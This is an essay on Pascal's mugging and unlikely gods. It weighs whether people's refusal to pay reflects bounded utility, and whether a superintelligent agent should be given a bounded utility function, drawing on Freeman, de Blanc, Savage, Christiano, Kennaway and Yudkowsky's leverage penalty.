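# Should a superintelligent agent treat possible gods the way people do?

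## The question and the argument from human conduct

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. It concerns promises and threats that are almost certainly empty but would matter enormously if they were real. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post about artificial intelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The stranger is claiming that our world is a computer simulation and that he has access to the computer outside it. Nearly everyone would keep the five dollars, but people disagree about why, and about whether a superintelligent agent, a machine that reasons and plans far better than any human, should do the same.

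3^^^^3 is the fourth number in a sequence that starts with 3^3, which is 27. The second, 3^^3, is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. The third, 3^^^3, is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes. There are not enough atoms in the known universe to write that number out, and 3^^^^3 is larger still.

Yudkowsky's point was that, on one well-known way of assigning probabilities, the lower probability of a bigger threat doesn't come close to offsetting its size. This method, the universal prior, goes back to Ray Solomonoff. Before any evidence comes in, it gives a hypothesis a probability of roughly 2 to the power of minus K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A hypothesis that needs 10 bits starts at about one in a thousand, one that needs 20 bits starts at about one in a million,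 and each further bit halves the probability. The rule is a formal version of Occam's razor, but it counts only the program's length and ignores how long the program would run or how much memory it would use.

A program that describes a world in which the mugger has magic powers is long, since it has to include the outside computer, his connection to it and a good deal else. His story therefore starts out far less probable than its few English words suggest. But the length of that program hardly depends on how many people he threatens. If one more arrow in the number adds four bits, going from 3^^3 to 3^^^3 divides the probability by 16, while the number of victims rises from 7.6 trillion to a tower of threes 7.6 trillion layers tall. Yudkowsky asked his readers to picture a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction still gives,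 near enough, 3^^^^3.

A person can decline to do this calculation. Yudkowsky expected that he and his readers would "wave off the whole matter with a laugh" and treat the mugger as a philosopher out for a fast buck. A machine can decline only if someone designs it to, because a chip does not check whether its program is sensible and correct it if not. If the program multiplies stakes by probabilities, and the tiny probabilities for and against paying do not cancel exactly, the remaining difference determines what the machine does, and the fate of the actual Earth is too small to affect the result.

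Yudkowsky then noticed that a mind that worked by Solomonoff's rule would compute the answer and act on it, without feeling that anything had gone wrong. He did feel that something had gone wrong, so he must have been checking the answer against some other standard, which he could not identify. Perhaps he had an instinct against arguments that anyone could use on him. Perhaps he disliked any plan that loses in the most probable case, or ignored very small probabilities entirely. Perhaps he was wrong and ought to worry about magical pranksters. He also considered penalising hypotheses that take a lot of computing, but called that a hack, because by the same reasoning one should suspect that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which would take much less computing. He offered no solution, but said he might have one if he could formalise his inner criterion.

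### Utility, credence and bounds

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for an agent. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson give the example of a bet that pays $10 if a coin lands heads and loses $1 if it lands tails. For someone who values every dollar the same, taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and declining it has an expected utility of 0. On the standard theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, so this agent takes the bet.

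The probabilities in such a sum are the agent's *credences*, its degrees of confidence in each claim. Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with numbers small enough to work with. In his version, a mugger who has forgotten his gun has to bargain. He promises the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet by the next day, and Pascal puts the chance of seeing the money at one in a thousand. The mugger then raises his offer to two thousand times, and Pascal reasonably replies that he finds the bigger promise much harder to believe.

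So the mugger instead asks for Pascal's credence that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep *any* promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Multiplying those days by his credence gives Pascal an expected gain of 100 happy days for the loss of one, so he hands over the wallet.

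Bostrom's Pascal has an *unbounded* utility function. Two thousand happy days are exactly twice as good to him as one thousand, and for any outcome, some other outcome is better by any amount you choose. A *bounded* utility function has a finite maximum and a finite minimum. Suppose Pascal's utility had a maximum of one million units, with his first extra happy day adding one unit and each later day adding slightly less than the one before. He would still prefer more days to fewer. But 1,000 quadrillion days would now be worth just under a million units to him, and at his stated credence the mugger's offer would have an expected value of about one ten-billionth of a unit. The wallet is worth one unit, so he would keep it. Offering more days would not help the mugger, because the prize is already worth almost the maximum.

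A utility scale can be unbounded, meaning it has no top, even if every outcome on it has a finite utility. In the same way, there is no largest whole number, yet every whole number is finite. The difference between unbounded and infinite utility matters a good deal when reasoning about possible gods.

### Pascal's wager and the many gods

Pascal argued, in notes published after his death as the *Pensées*, that a reasonable person should bet on God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the standard modern reconstruction. If God exists and you have wagered for him, your reward is infinite. Every other outcome, including a pious life in a godless world, has some finite value. You should give God's existence some positive probability, however small, and any positive number times infinity is infinity. Wagering for God therefore has infinite expected utility, while wagering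 against him has finite expected utility, so you should wager for him.

The best-known reply is that this argument works for too many gods. Diderot remarked that an imam could reason this way just as well. J. L. Mackie added the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin, and James Cargile showed how easily one can invent more by imagining, for every real number, a god who likes contemplating that number above all else. Some of these possible gods would reward opposite choices. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* include Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. Yudkowsky described a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven. If each of these beings has some probability and offers an infinite reward, every course of action has the same infinite expectation, so the calculation no longer favours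 Pascal's God or any other.

George Schlesinger proposed breaking the tie between bets with infinite expectation by taking the most probable one, which makes the relative likelihood of the gods matter again. Where the bets do cancel, they cancel because half of infinity is as large as all of it, so differences in probability don't change the expectation.

When the stakes are finite, a difference in credence can decide between the options. Suppose, using Bostrom's figures again, that you give a credence of two in 10 quadrillion to a being who rewards you for paying, and one in 10 quadrillion to a being who rewards you for refusing. If both rewards are infinite, the two options tie. If both are 1,000 quadrillion happy days, paying is worth 200 expected days and refusing is worth 100, so you should pay. The options would then tie only if the two credences matched exactly, and the larger the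 stakes, the smaller the mismatch needed to change the decision. A 2025 post, *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, says the many-gods reply tells against infinite utility functions "but not quite against unbounded ones".

A wager can outweigh everything else even if its reward is finite. Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal was addressing a finite number of people. Among those who give God any chance at all, someone gives him the smallest chance, and a large enough finite reward will outweigh the drawbacks of wagering even for that person.

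There is a defence of cancelling in the finite case. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that the mugger's trick is to draw attention to one remote possibility while leaving its counterparts out of view. Perhaps the next stranger in the alley will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he *refused*. Pascal has no reason to think the far-fetched rewards for refusing are worth less, taken together, than the far-fetched rewards for paying, so he can strike out both. They add that someone with such powers would hardly need a wallet, which makes the demand itself evidence that the mugger is lying. As an account of how a sensible person might think in an alley, this seems right to me​

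A machine that computes a figure for every possibility is in a different position from people. It can have no reason to favour either side without finding the two exactly equal, and with 3^^^^3 lives in the sum, even a difference in the last decimal place would decide the result.

### Four premises

Tim Freeman used the term "unlikely gods" for very improbable beings with vast power over outcomes. In 2011 he dared readers with unbounded utility to send him all their money in case he was one. The argument from human conduct uses the way people treat such gods to give advice about machines. People are indifferent to them, and if the possible gods do not reliably cancel each other out, that indifference needs another explanation. It may be that there is a limit to how much any outcome can matter to people.

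1. People do not act on unlikely gods.
2. The best explanation is that their values are bounded, so that no promise or threat can count for more than a fixed amount.
3. Those values are not an error.
4. A superintelligent agent should share them.

If all four hold, the designers of such an agent should give it a bounded utility function.

Premise 1 is a claim about behaviour. It covers more than muggers because, as Hájek and Jackson observe, any passer-by might be a magician who would repay your wallet a quadrillion times over, and nobody hands wallets to passers-by. To deny the premise, one would have to find people who do let tiny chances of enormous rewards determine how they live, or at least how they spend. Buyers of lottery tickets are obvious candidates.

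Most of the rival views deny premise 2. They accept that people refuse but explain the refusal some other way. In Bostrom's example, Pascal would keep his wallet if his utilities had a low enough ceiling. He would also keep it if, on hearing the figure of 1,000 quadrillion days, he cut his credence to below one in 1,000 quadrillion, since the expected gain would then be less than the one day he gives up. Some writers would build a cut of this kind into the prior as a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability that you can affect N people in proportion to N. Hiller and Hasan also explain the refusal by probabilities, but they appeal to matching chances on the other side. Pascal might also have a rule of ignoring any outcome less probable than, say, one in a trillion, however large it is. The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith has defended a version of this rule, which is called small-probability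 discounting. Pascal would act the same way in every case, but a designer who wanted a machine to do likewise would have to know which explanation was true, because a ceiling belongs in the utility function, a penalty in the prior and a threshold in the decision rule.

Other writers think the refusal is a mistake. Some of them accept fanaticism, the view that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than a modest certain good if the outcome is good enough. For example, a fanatic thinks a one-in-10,000 chance of some large enough finite good is better than a donation that is sure to save 1,000 lives, and that for any smaller chance, some finite good is also large enough. A fanatic can reject either premise 2 or premise 3. If people's real values are unbounded and bias or inattention keeps them from acting on those values, premise 2 is false. If their real values are bounded but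 ought not to be, premise 2 is true and premise 3 is false.

One could also accept the argument's claims about people and still reject premise 4. Humans have too little time and computing power to weigh many improbable gods before deciding what to do with five dollars, but a superintelligent agent might be able to. It might also be able to build or become something with godlike powers, in which case some of the vast stakes that people can safely dismiss would be real possibilities for it.

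## The case that people have bounded values and machines should too

Freeman's dare to readers with unbounded utility was based on a serious argument. He posted the dare on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and called it the St. Petersburg mugging, after a gambling puzzle that Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738.

### Freeman's offer

In the original game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $1 if the first toss is heads, and doubles with every tail before the first head. You have a half chance of $1, a quarter chance of $2, an eighth chance of $4, and so on. Each possibility adds 50 cents to your expected winnings, and since there is no limit to the number of tails, your expected winnings are infinite. You should apparently pay any price the casino asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* cites Ian Hacking's estimate that few of us would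 pay even $25.

Bernoulli answered that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. If the value of extra money falls quickly enough, the gamble's expected utility is modest even though its prizes keep doubling. Freeman blocked this answer by making the prizes utility instead of money.

In his version, you send him a dollar. If he is a god, he flips a coin until it lands heads, counts the tails, N, and gives you a universe worth at least 2^N units to you. The chance of getting N tails and then a head is (1/2)^(N+1), so each possible N adds at least (1/2)^(N+1) × 2^N, or half a unit, to your expected utility. There are infinitely many possible values of N, so the total has no limit. This works only if your utility is unbounded, because otherwise, past some N, no universe would be worth 2^N units to you.

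Freeman told his readers that the offer was false, but a reader with unbounded utility still has to give some positive probability to his being a god who was lying about that. If the reader puts that probability at one in 10^100, each term in the sum becomes 10^100 times smaller, but there are still infinitely many terms of the same size, so the sum is still infinite. Bostrom's mugger had to find out Pascal's credence and then name a prize big enough to beat it, whereas Freeman's offer works against any credence above zero. The same reasoning applies to each further dollar, so the reader should keep sending dollars until none are left.

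A ceiling on utility prevents this. If nothing can be worth more than a million units to you, the prizes double as before up to 19 tails and stay at a million from 20 tails onwards. The first 20 terms of the expected value add up to 10 units, and all the later ones together add slightly less than one. So the game would be worth about 11 units if you were certain that Freeman was a god, and practically nothing if the probability is one in 10^100.

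Freeman concluded that a reader who understood the offer and kept the money either had a bounded utility function, was on reflection not maximising expected utility, or had found a flaw in the post. The inference from refusal to bounded utility is more a matter of definition than it looks. For someone who maximises expected utility, having unbounded utility means being willing to make the fanatic's trade of a sure good for a tiny chance of a good enough prize. Such a person contradicts himself if he claims unbounded utility but would refuse every such trade, however good the prize. He can still consistently turn down real muggers, but only by disputing the probabilities.

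### Shulman's objection and the apple

Carl Shulman, replying under the post, argued that Freeman's example was flawed. If paying has infinite expected utility, so does not paying, because a reader who keeps the dollar today might still send it tomorrow, or might happen to please some other god. Hájek had raised the same difficulty for Pascal. You could flip a coin to decide whether to wager for God, or even set out to sin, and still have infinite expected utility, because there would be some chance that you wagered for him anyway.

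So the infinite sum gives you no reason to prefer paying. For that, you would need a number system in which some infinite expectations are larger than others. One candidate is the hyperreal numbers, which add infinitely large and infinitely small quantities to the ordinary ones. But an agent that can compare infinite expectations will also notice that Freeman is a poor prospect. It would do better to keep the dollar in case a more plausible god turned up, or to spend it on research that might uncover a real source of infinite value. Shulman allowed that a demonstration of power, such as turning the Sun into cheese, would change things.

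Freeman replied that he cared less about whether anyone took his particular offer than about whether a hungry person with an apple could decide to eat it by thinking about the apple. With unbounded utility, he argued, the person also has to consider whether some improbable god disapproves of apple-eating and whether another promotes it, because either possibility could outweigh the hunger. Someone who thinks about a million unlikely gods before eating an apple is, in Freeman's word, "broken". Nobody could consider a million gods, so in practice the decision would depend on whichever ones had come to the person's attention in the last minute.

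Freeman had the same worry about machines. An artificial agent with unbounded utility would have to balance an enormous number of very improbable, very large consequences of each ordinary act. It could not search them all, and he had no confidence that it would weigh the ones it found as he would like. If the agent's utility is bounded, most of these possibilities cannot make enough difference to be worth considering, so it can focus on the act's ordinary consequences.

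Shulman answered that an agent driven by unlikely gods would eat lunch too. A starving agent is worse at everything, including pleasing gods, so any combination of values and beliefs that leads an agent to give in to the mugger also leads it to eat. He asked Freeman for a case in which bounded and unbounded utility lead to different actions. Freeman could offer only a version of the mugging that left out all but one of the competing gods, and said that he should retreat and reconsider.

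Another commenter asked why the agent would have to consider the gods one at a time. It might be able to prove that eating pleases more of them than fasting does, just as one can prove something about all even numbers without listing them. And a machine that considered only the possibilities it had recently noticed would have problems with any utility function.

Shulman was right about the apple, but his reply fails if the example changes slightly. Suppose a person who slightly prefers apples must choose between an apple and an equally nourishing pear. Both fruits serve the person's further goals equally well, including survival, so the slight preference should decide the choice. But if utility is unbounded and some god is even minutely more likely to favour pears than apples, a large enough reward reverses the choice. The same is true of a machine choosing between two ways of helping somebody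 that take the same resources.

Shulman and Freeman agreed on the human question. Shulman thought that a bounded utility function usually described people's behavior and intuitions in these cases better. He said his own was bounded, and pointed out that a bound on value does not have to be a bound on *stuff*. He would rather live forever than live for 10,000 years, but only by a finite amount. A bounded function can also give weight to the *probability* of attaining infinite welfare. Schlesinger's tie-breaker for Pascal's wager, which is to choose the most probable of the infinite bets, has much the same effect. An agent that follows it behaves roughly as if it had a bounded scale on which every infinite reward was worth 1 and everything else was worth 0.

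Not everyone in the discussion accepted that their values were bounded. One participant thought he probably valued each additional person equally, so that a trillion happy people would be exactly a thousand times as good as a billion. He didn't want to rule that out just because nobody had yet found a decision theory that could handle it. He also cited a common saying on the forum, that the utility function is "not up for grabs", meaning you shouldn't change what you value to make the mathematics easier.

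Freeman agreed with the saying but denied that introspection tells you what your utility function is. It is an empirical question whether a person acts, even approximately, as if a particular function described their values, and he thought nobody acts as if theirs were unbounded. Someone else observed that the saying applies less to machines, because you can choose an AI's utility function even though you can't choose your own. If nobody can make unbounded utility functions work, that is a good reason to build only agents with bounded ones.

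### A ceiling in numbers

It is easier to see what a bounded agent would do with an actual function. Let an agent value saving n lives at

U(n) = n / (n + K), where K = 10^10.

Saving nobody has a utility of 0, and saving 10 billion people, a little more than the population of the Earth, has a utility of 0.5. Saving more people brings the utility closer to 1, but it never reaches 1. For small numbers, utility is almost proportional to the number of people saved, so one life is worth about 10^-10 and a thousand lives are worth about a thousand times as much.

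Suppose a mugger asks this agent for five dollars that could otherwise do good worth a thousandth of a life. The utility of that good is 10^-3 × 10^-10 = 10^-13. If the mugger offers to spare 3^^^^3 people, the utility at stake is almost exactly 1, so the agent should pay if and only if it thinks the chance that he is telling the truth is greater than 10^-13, or one in ten trillion. For an agent that valued every life equally, with no ceiling, the threshold would fall toward zero as the number of lives grew.

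| Lives the mugger offers to save | Credence needed with U(n) = n/(n+K) | Credence needed if every life counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10^-6 | 10^-6 |
| 1 million | about 10^-9 | 10^-9 |
| 10 billion | 2 × 10^-13 | 10^-13 |
| 1 trillion | about 10^-13 | 10^-15 |
| 10^20 | about 10^-13 | 10^-23 |
| 3^^^^3 | about 10^-13 | far too small to write out |

When up to a few billion lives are at stake, the bounded and unbounded agents behave almost identically, and the bounded one will act on a fairly small chance of preventing an ordinary catastrophe. Beyond that scale, the mugger can persuade the bounded agent only by making himself more believable, which is much harder than naming a larger number.

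*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues that an agent that gives in to a mugging will hand money to anyone who tries it, while a bounded agent can't be exploited this way. That is true only if the bounded agent's credences in muggers stay below the threshold for paying. Bostrom's Pascal, whose credence is one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16), would keep his wallet. At one in a trillion he would hand it over, and people probably can't tell those two degrees of doubt apart by feel. The threshold also depends on the ceiling, K. If K were 10^20, the agent would pay at any credence above 10^-23, and Pascal would lose his wallet even at his original credence. So a designer has to choose how high to set the ceiling, and any ceiling has drawbacks when vast numbers of lives really are at stake.

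### Arguments that need no facts about people

The sum in Freeman's offer and the thresholds in the table are arithmetic and don't depend on facts about people. Freeman relies on such facts when he infers the reader's values from the reader's refusal, and he makes a judgement about people when he calls the apple-eater broken. There are also purely mathematical arguments for bounding a machine's values. If one of them succeeds, a designer can reach the conclusion about machines without the first three premises of the argument from human conduct. Such an argument wouldn't show that people's own values are bounded, since people don't use the universal prior or follow any set of axioms very closely, and it wouldn't settle how high to set the ceiling.

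Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University, proved two theorems about agents that reason in roughly Solomonoff's way. In the first, from de Blanc (2007), *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, the agent faces something like a black box. It puts in a whole number, the box returns another whole number, and the agent's utility depends on what comes out. The agent has tried a finite number of inputs and wants to know what a new one is worth. De Blanc assumed the following:

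- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen so far. (A computable rule is one that some computer program could carry out.)
- Those probabilities never drop below a positive floor that a program could calculate. The probabilities themselves need not be calculable.
- Utility is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded function that a program could calculate.

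Under these assumptions, the expected utility of the new input is undefined because the sum over all the agent's hypotheses does not converge.

The proof relies on a fact about computer programs. Suppose we put all programs in a numbered list, run the first thousand on the new input, ignore any that never finish, and record the largest number that comes out. We then do the same for the first million and the first billion. The record grows so fast that it overtakes every function a program could calculate, and does so infinitely often. If some calculable function stayed ahead of the record forever, one could use it to write a program that prints a number larger than the record at its own place in the list, which is impossible. These records are related to the Busy Beaver numbers in computer science.

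De Blanc then turned each record-holding program into a hypothesis about the box. The hypothesis agrees with every past observation, but for the new input it predicts an output whose utility, good or bad, is at least as large as the record. Because this conversion is mechanical, a program could calculate a lower bound on the hypothesis's probability, and how large a utility would have to be to make up for a probability that small. The records exceed that figure infinitely often, so infinitely many hypotheses contribute at least 1, or at most −1, to the sum, and it cannot converge. If utility has a ceiling and a floor, the sum always converges, because the probabilities add up to one.

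De Blanc's theorem, unlike Yudkowsky's story, doesn't require anyone to make a threat. The agent's own hypotheses already include worlds with absurdly high stakes, and these prevent it from calculating the expected utility of any untried action, including refusing to pay.

The second theorem, in de Blanc (2009), *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, deals with an agent that repeatedly acts and perceives. The agent's utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions, and it chooses among policies, which are complete plans for responding to whatever it sees. This is the setting of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideally intelligent machine. If utility has no ceiling, in a way that a program could verify, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If it has no floor either, every policy's expected utility is undefined. The agent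 then cannot use expected utility to choose between policies.

De Blanc considered the weakest assumption in his theorem to be that utility depends only on perceptions. He compared it to supposing that a person cares about perceiving their family and friends but not about the family and friends themselves. The theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that cared about the world directly, and whether its expected utilities converged would depend on what it cared about. He also listed other ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion, such as using a utility function that no program can calculate or leaving some computable worlds out of the hypotheses. He thought bounding utility might be the simplest approach. None of the alternatives looks easy to build. A machine can hardly work with a utility function that it can't calculate, and a designer who excluded some worlds would need to know in advance which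 ones were safe to ignore.

### Savage's axioms and Christiano's lottery

De Blanc assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and asked whether the sums converge. The statistician Leonard Savage had earlier derived expected-utility maximisation from axioms that a rational agent's preferences ought to satisfy. He proved that any agent who satisfies them acts as if it had probabilities and a utility function and chose the option with the highest expected utility. The axioms also imply that the utility function is bounded, which Savage didn't know when he formulated them. The proof is Peter Fishburn's, and Savage's second edition reports it.

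The argument rests mainly on an axiom called P7. Roughly, if you like gamble A at least as much as each prize that gamble B could give you, you must like A at least as much as B. It is hard to imagine a sensible person disagreeing. But suppose utility has no ceiling. Let A be the St. Petersburg game, with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in units of utility, and let B be the same game with the smallest prize raised from 1 to 2. B is better than A, since it is never worse and pays more half the time.

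A is also better than any single prize in B. If the prize is 1,024 units, for example, the first 2,050 branches of A are worth half a unit each, or 1,025 units altogether, and the remaining branches can only add to that. The same reasoning applies to every other prize in B, so by P7, A must be at least as good as B. This contradicts B being better than A. If utility has a ceiling, the contradiction goes away, because some of B's prizes are then close enough to the ceiling to be better than playing A.

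An earlier theorem of the same kind, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, does not imply a bound, but it covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. An agent could satisfy its axioms with an unbounded utility function, but that function might not describe the agent's preferences about gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The LessWrong contributor Sniffnoy argued that the theorem is no real alternative, because almost any choice might have infinitely many possible outcomes. In his view, many of the paradoxes about Pascal's mugging arise because people insist both that utility is unbounded and that expected utility works for infinite gambles, which are incompatible claims.

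Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) reached a similar result from much weaker assumptions. A lottery could offer a series of prizes worth 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each worth more than twice the last, while getting nothing is worth 0. It gives a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of the prize worth 1, a 1/8 chance of the prize worth 3, a 1/16 chance of the prize worth 7, and so on.

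We can now improve every outcome of this lottery. We replace "nothing" with a coin toss between the 1 and nothing, which is obviously better. We replace the 1 with a coin toss between the 3 and nothing, which is worth 1.5, and the 3 with a toss between the 7 and nothing, which is worth 3.5, and so on forever. Since every outcome is now better, the new lottery should be better than the old one. But in the new lottery, the chance of the 1 is half of 1/2, which is 1/4. The chance of the 3 is half of 1/4, which is 1/8. The chance of the 7 is 1/16, and the chance of nothing is the remaining 1/2. These are the same odds as before, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

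The proof assumes only that nothing is better than itself and that improving every branch of a lottery improves the lottery. It relies on which options the agent prefers, and the example uses numbers only for convenience. So replacing ordinary numbers with hyperreals, which Shulman had mentioned as a way of comparing infinite bets, doesn't help. Anyone who wants to keep unbounded utility must give up the principle about improving every branch or refuse to consider lotteries like this one.

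A more practical problem had also put Christiano off unbounded utility before he had any impossibility results. When he tried to answer questions such as how valuable it is to speed up technological progress, he found that on a conventional utilitarian view the St. Petersburg-like cases seemed overwhelmingly important, even before he considered any exotic hypotheses.

### Kennaway's reply

Richard Kennaway thought that if Savage's axioms imply bounded utility, something must be wrong with the axioms. His *Utility need not be bounded* (2020) compares the problem to one in calculus. The integral of a function is, roughly, the area under its curve. Some functions have an infinite integral, and some, like the sine wave over the whole number line, have none. Mathematicians define integrals for simple functions first, extend the definition as far as limits allow, and accept that some functions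 are left out, rather than concluding that the real numbers must be bounded.

Kennaway revised Savage's axioms in the same spirit. His agent starts with preferences about gambles that have finitely many outcomes, and infinite gambles come in only as limits of these. His axioms admit the St. Petersburg game and give it infinite utility. They exclude the version in which every second prize is a loss (1, −2, 4, −8 and so on), because the running total of its expected utility swings between 1/2 and 0 forever. Every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies Kennaway's, but Kennaway's allow agents with unbounded utility too. He adds that Savage's axioms exclude some harmless games. If the prize rises by one unit with each tail instead of doubling, the game has an expected utility of just 2, but an agent that obeys Savage's axioms can't have preferences about it, because the prizes have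 no upper limit.

This defeats the claim that rationality *requires* bounded utility, if the only evidence for that claim is that Savage's axioms imply it. But Kennaway's agent values all games with infinite utility equally, so it is indifferent between the St. Petersburg game and the same game with every prize one unit larger. Few people have firm views about such comparisons, so this may be tolerable, but an example from the discussion of Christiano's post is harder to accept. In it, an agent faces a 99% chance of a billion years of torture and a 1% chance of playing the St. Petersburg game. If the game has infinite utility, swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the expected utility, so the agent would be indifferent to the swap.

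A critic of Kennaway objected that claiming to have rescued unbounded utility by excluding certain games was like claiming to have invented a perfect voting system after ruling out the elections in which it fails. Some people give a small credence to being offered one of the excluded games, and they have preferences about what to do. Kennaway answered that his theory excludes fewer games than Savage's, and that a game outside the theory doesn't need a probability. A person can give this answer, but it is much harder for a machine with the universal prior, because some computer programs describe worlds in which a being offers exactly those games, and the machine must give each of those worlds a positive probability.

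A commenter under Christiano's post suggested a more promising way to keep unbounded utility. The commenter didn't like unbounded utility but thought it basically acceptable if extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are improbable enough for the sums to converge. If an agent's sums converge at the start, they will still converge after any observation to which it had given a positive probability. Suppose the average absolute value of its utilities, weighted by its starting probabilities, is a finite number M, and it then observes something to which it had given a probability of q. The new average can be at most M/q. If q was one in a million, the average may have grown a millionfold, but it is still finite.

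De Blanc's first theorem shows, however, that the universal prior does not meet this condition for any unbounded utility function that a program could compute. A prior that did meet it would have to exclude some computable worlds or give some of them probabilities below any lower bound a program could compute. A designer who chose such a prior would leave the utility function unchanged and have the agent assign less probability to the vast stakes.

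## The case that people refuse because of the probabilities, not the stakes

A reader of Freeman's post suggested a prior of this kind. Let GOD(N) be the claim that Freeman can give you at least 2^N units of utility. Anyone who can grant a larger prize can also grant a smaller one, so your credence in GOD(N) should never rise as N grows. The reader proposed that it fall quickly, as 4^-N. Your credence would then be one in four that Freeman can grant at least two units, about one in a million for 1,024 units, and about one in a trillion for a million units.

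This makes Freeman's coin game worth a finite amount. You now multiply each term of the original sum by 4^-N, the chance that he can pay:

(1/2)^(N+1) × 2^N × 4^-N = (1/2) × 4^-N.

The terms are 1/2, 1/8, 1/32 and so on, which add up to two-thirds of a unit, before allowing for Freeman's admission that the offer was false. If a mugger simply names a prize of U units, his promise gets a credence of 1/U², so its expected value is 1/U, and doubling the prize halves that value.

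None of this requires a ceiling on utility. If people reason in roughly this way, premise 2 of the argument from human conduct is false, and their refusal is not evidence about whether their values are bounded. We have some reason to think people do reason this way. Bostrom's Pascal found the bigger promise harder to believe, and most of us would say the same. A ceiling alone could never make a bigger promise count for *less* than a smaller one.

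Freeman recommended a credence of zero in practice, but he doubted that the universal prior would assign zero. A program for an all-powerful god can be short. The god stops time, reads the state of the universe, writes in a different state and starts time again. The program doesn't contain N, and adding a limit would make it longer. If the program takes 1,000 bits, your credence in GOD(N) never falls below about 2^-1000, however large N is. But 4^-N drops below that figure once N passes 500, so the terms of Freeman's sum stop shrinking and the total is infinite again.

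Probabilities have to add up to one, but that doesn't mean they eventually shrink faster than the prizes grow. In the St. Petersburg game, the chances add up to one and the prizes grow as fast as the chances shrink. Under the universal prior, the prizes can grow much faster than the probabilities shrink, because numbers like 3^^^^3 have such short descriptions.

The 4^-N prior also gives zero credence to a god with no limit, and no finite amount of evidence can raise a credence of zero. Its proposer accepted this, arguing that a fair coin also has zero probability of landing heads forever and nobody thinks that is closed-minded. Another reader asked what he would do if physicists found a well-supported theory of everything that implied such a god, which seems to me harder to dismiss.

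### The leverage penalty

The proposer chose 4^-N mainly on the grounds that gigantic promises undermine their own credibility, and that otherwise you get mugged. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a better reason in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. If the fate of N people depends on one person's decision, then only about one person in N can be the one who decides. So before you look at any evidence about who you are, you should think it very unlikely that you are that person.

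Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). He loosened the count to let up to ten people share responsibility for an outcome and up to ten decisions settle any one person's fate. An agent picked at random then has at most a 100/N chance of being responsible for N people, a limit called the *leverage penalty*. Multiplying the N lives at stake by a probability of about 1/N cancels the N, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

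The penalty isn't enough without the universal prior's penalty for long programs. Suppose you gave exactly 1/N to a mugger's claim that he would save N people for five dollars. You could haggle him down to saving N/500 people for a penny. You would give that claim a probability of 500/N, so you would buy one expected life for a penny instead of five dollars. Worse, each possible N contributes N × 1/N = 1 to the expected value, so the total grows without limit. With both penalties, the sum should converge. De Blanc's first theorem doesn't apply, because some short programs print numbers so large that 1/N falls below any lower bound a program could calculate.

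Yudkowsky then told a story about what might go wrong. A man in an alley offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. (A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros.) You refuse because the probability that you could do so much good is about one in a googolplex. Then a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, people in the next street start screaming, and an image of the man sitting at a keyboard appears, but you still refuse.

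If you follow the rule, getting from one in a googolplex to even odds takes more than a googol bits of evidence, because each bit can only double the odds. Yudkowsky estimated that the eyes supply about a megabit per second after the brain's first stage of processing, or roughly 3 × 10^15 bits in a century. Whatever you saw, it would be more likely that your neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to produce the experience. This makes you a "Pascal's Muggle", someone who cannot notice magic happening in front of him.

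Later in the story, a colleague at your physics institute finds some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. You work out that if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. That would give everyone now alive enormous leverage over the future, so you tell her the equations must be false. This is worse than losing an argument with a mugger, because a prior that was supposed to protect you from muggers has led you to reject good physics.

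The penalty is less extreme at the scale of the universe we can see. Yudkowsky supposed, very loosely, that the reachable galaxies could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that their fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have ever lived. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then around 10^-68. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, which you can get by looking around the room. So the leverage penalty doesn't require us to dismiss the risk of human extinction as a mugging.

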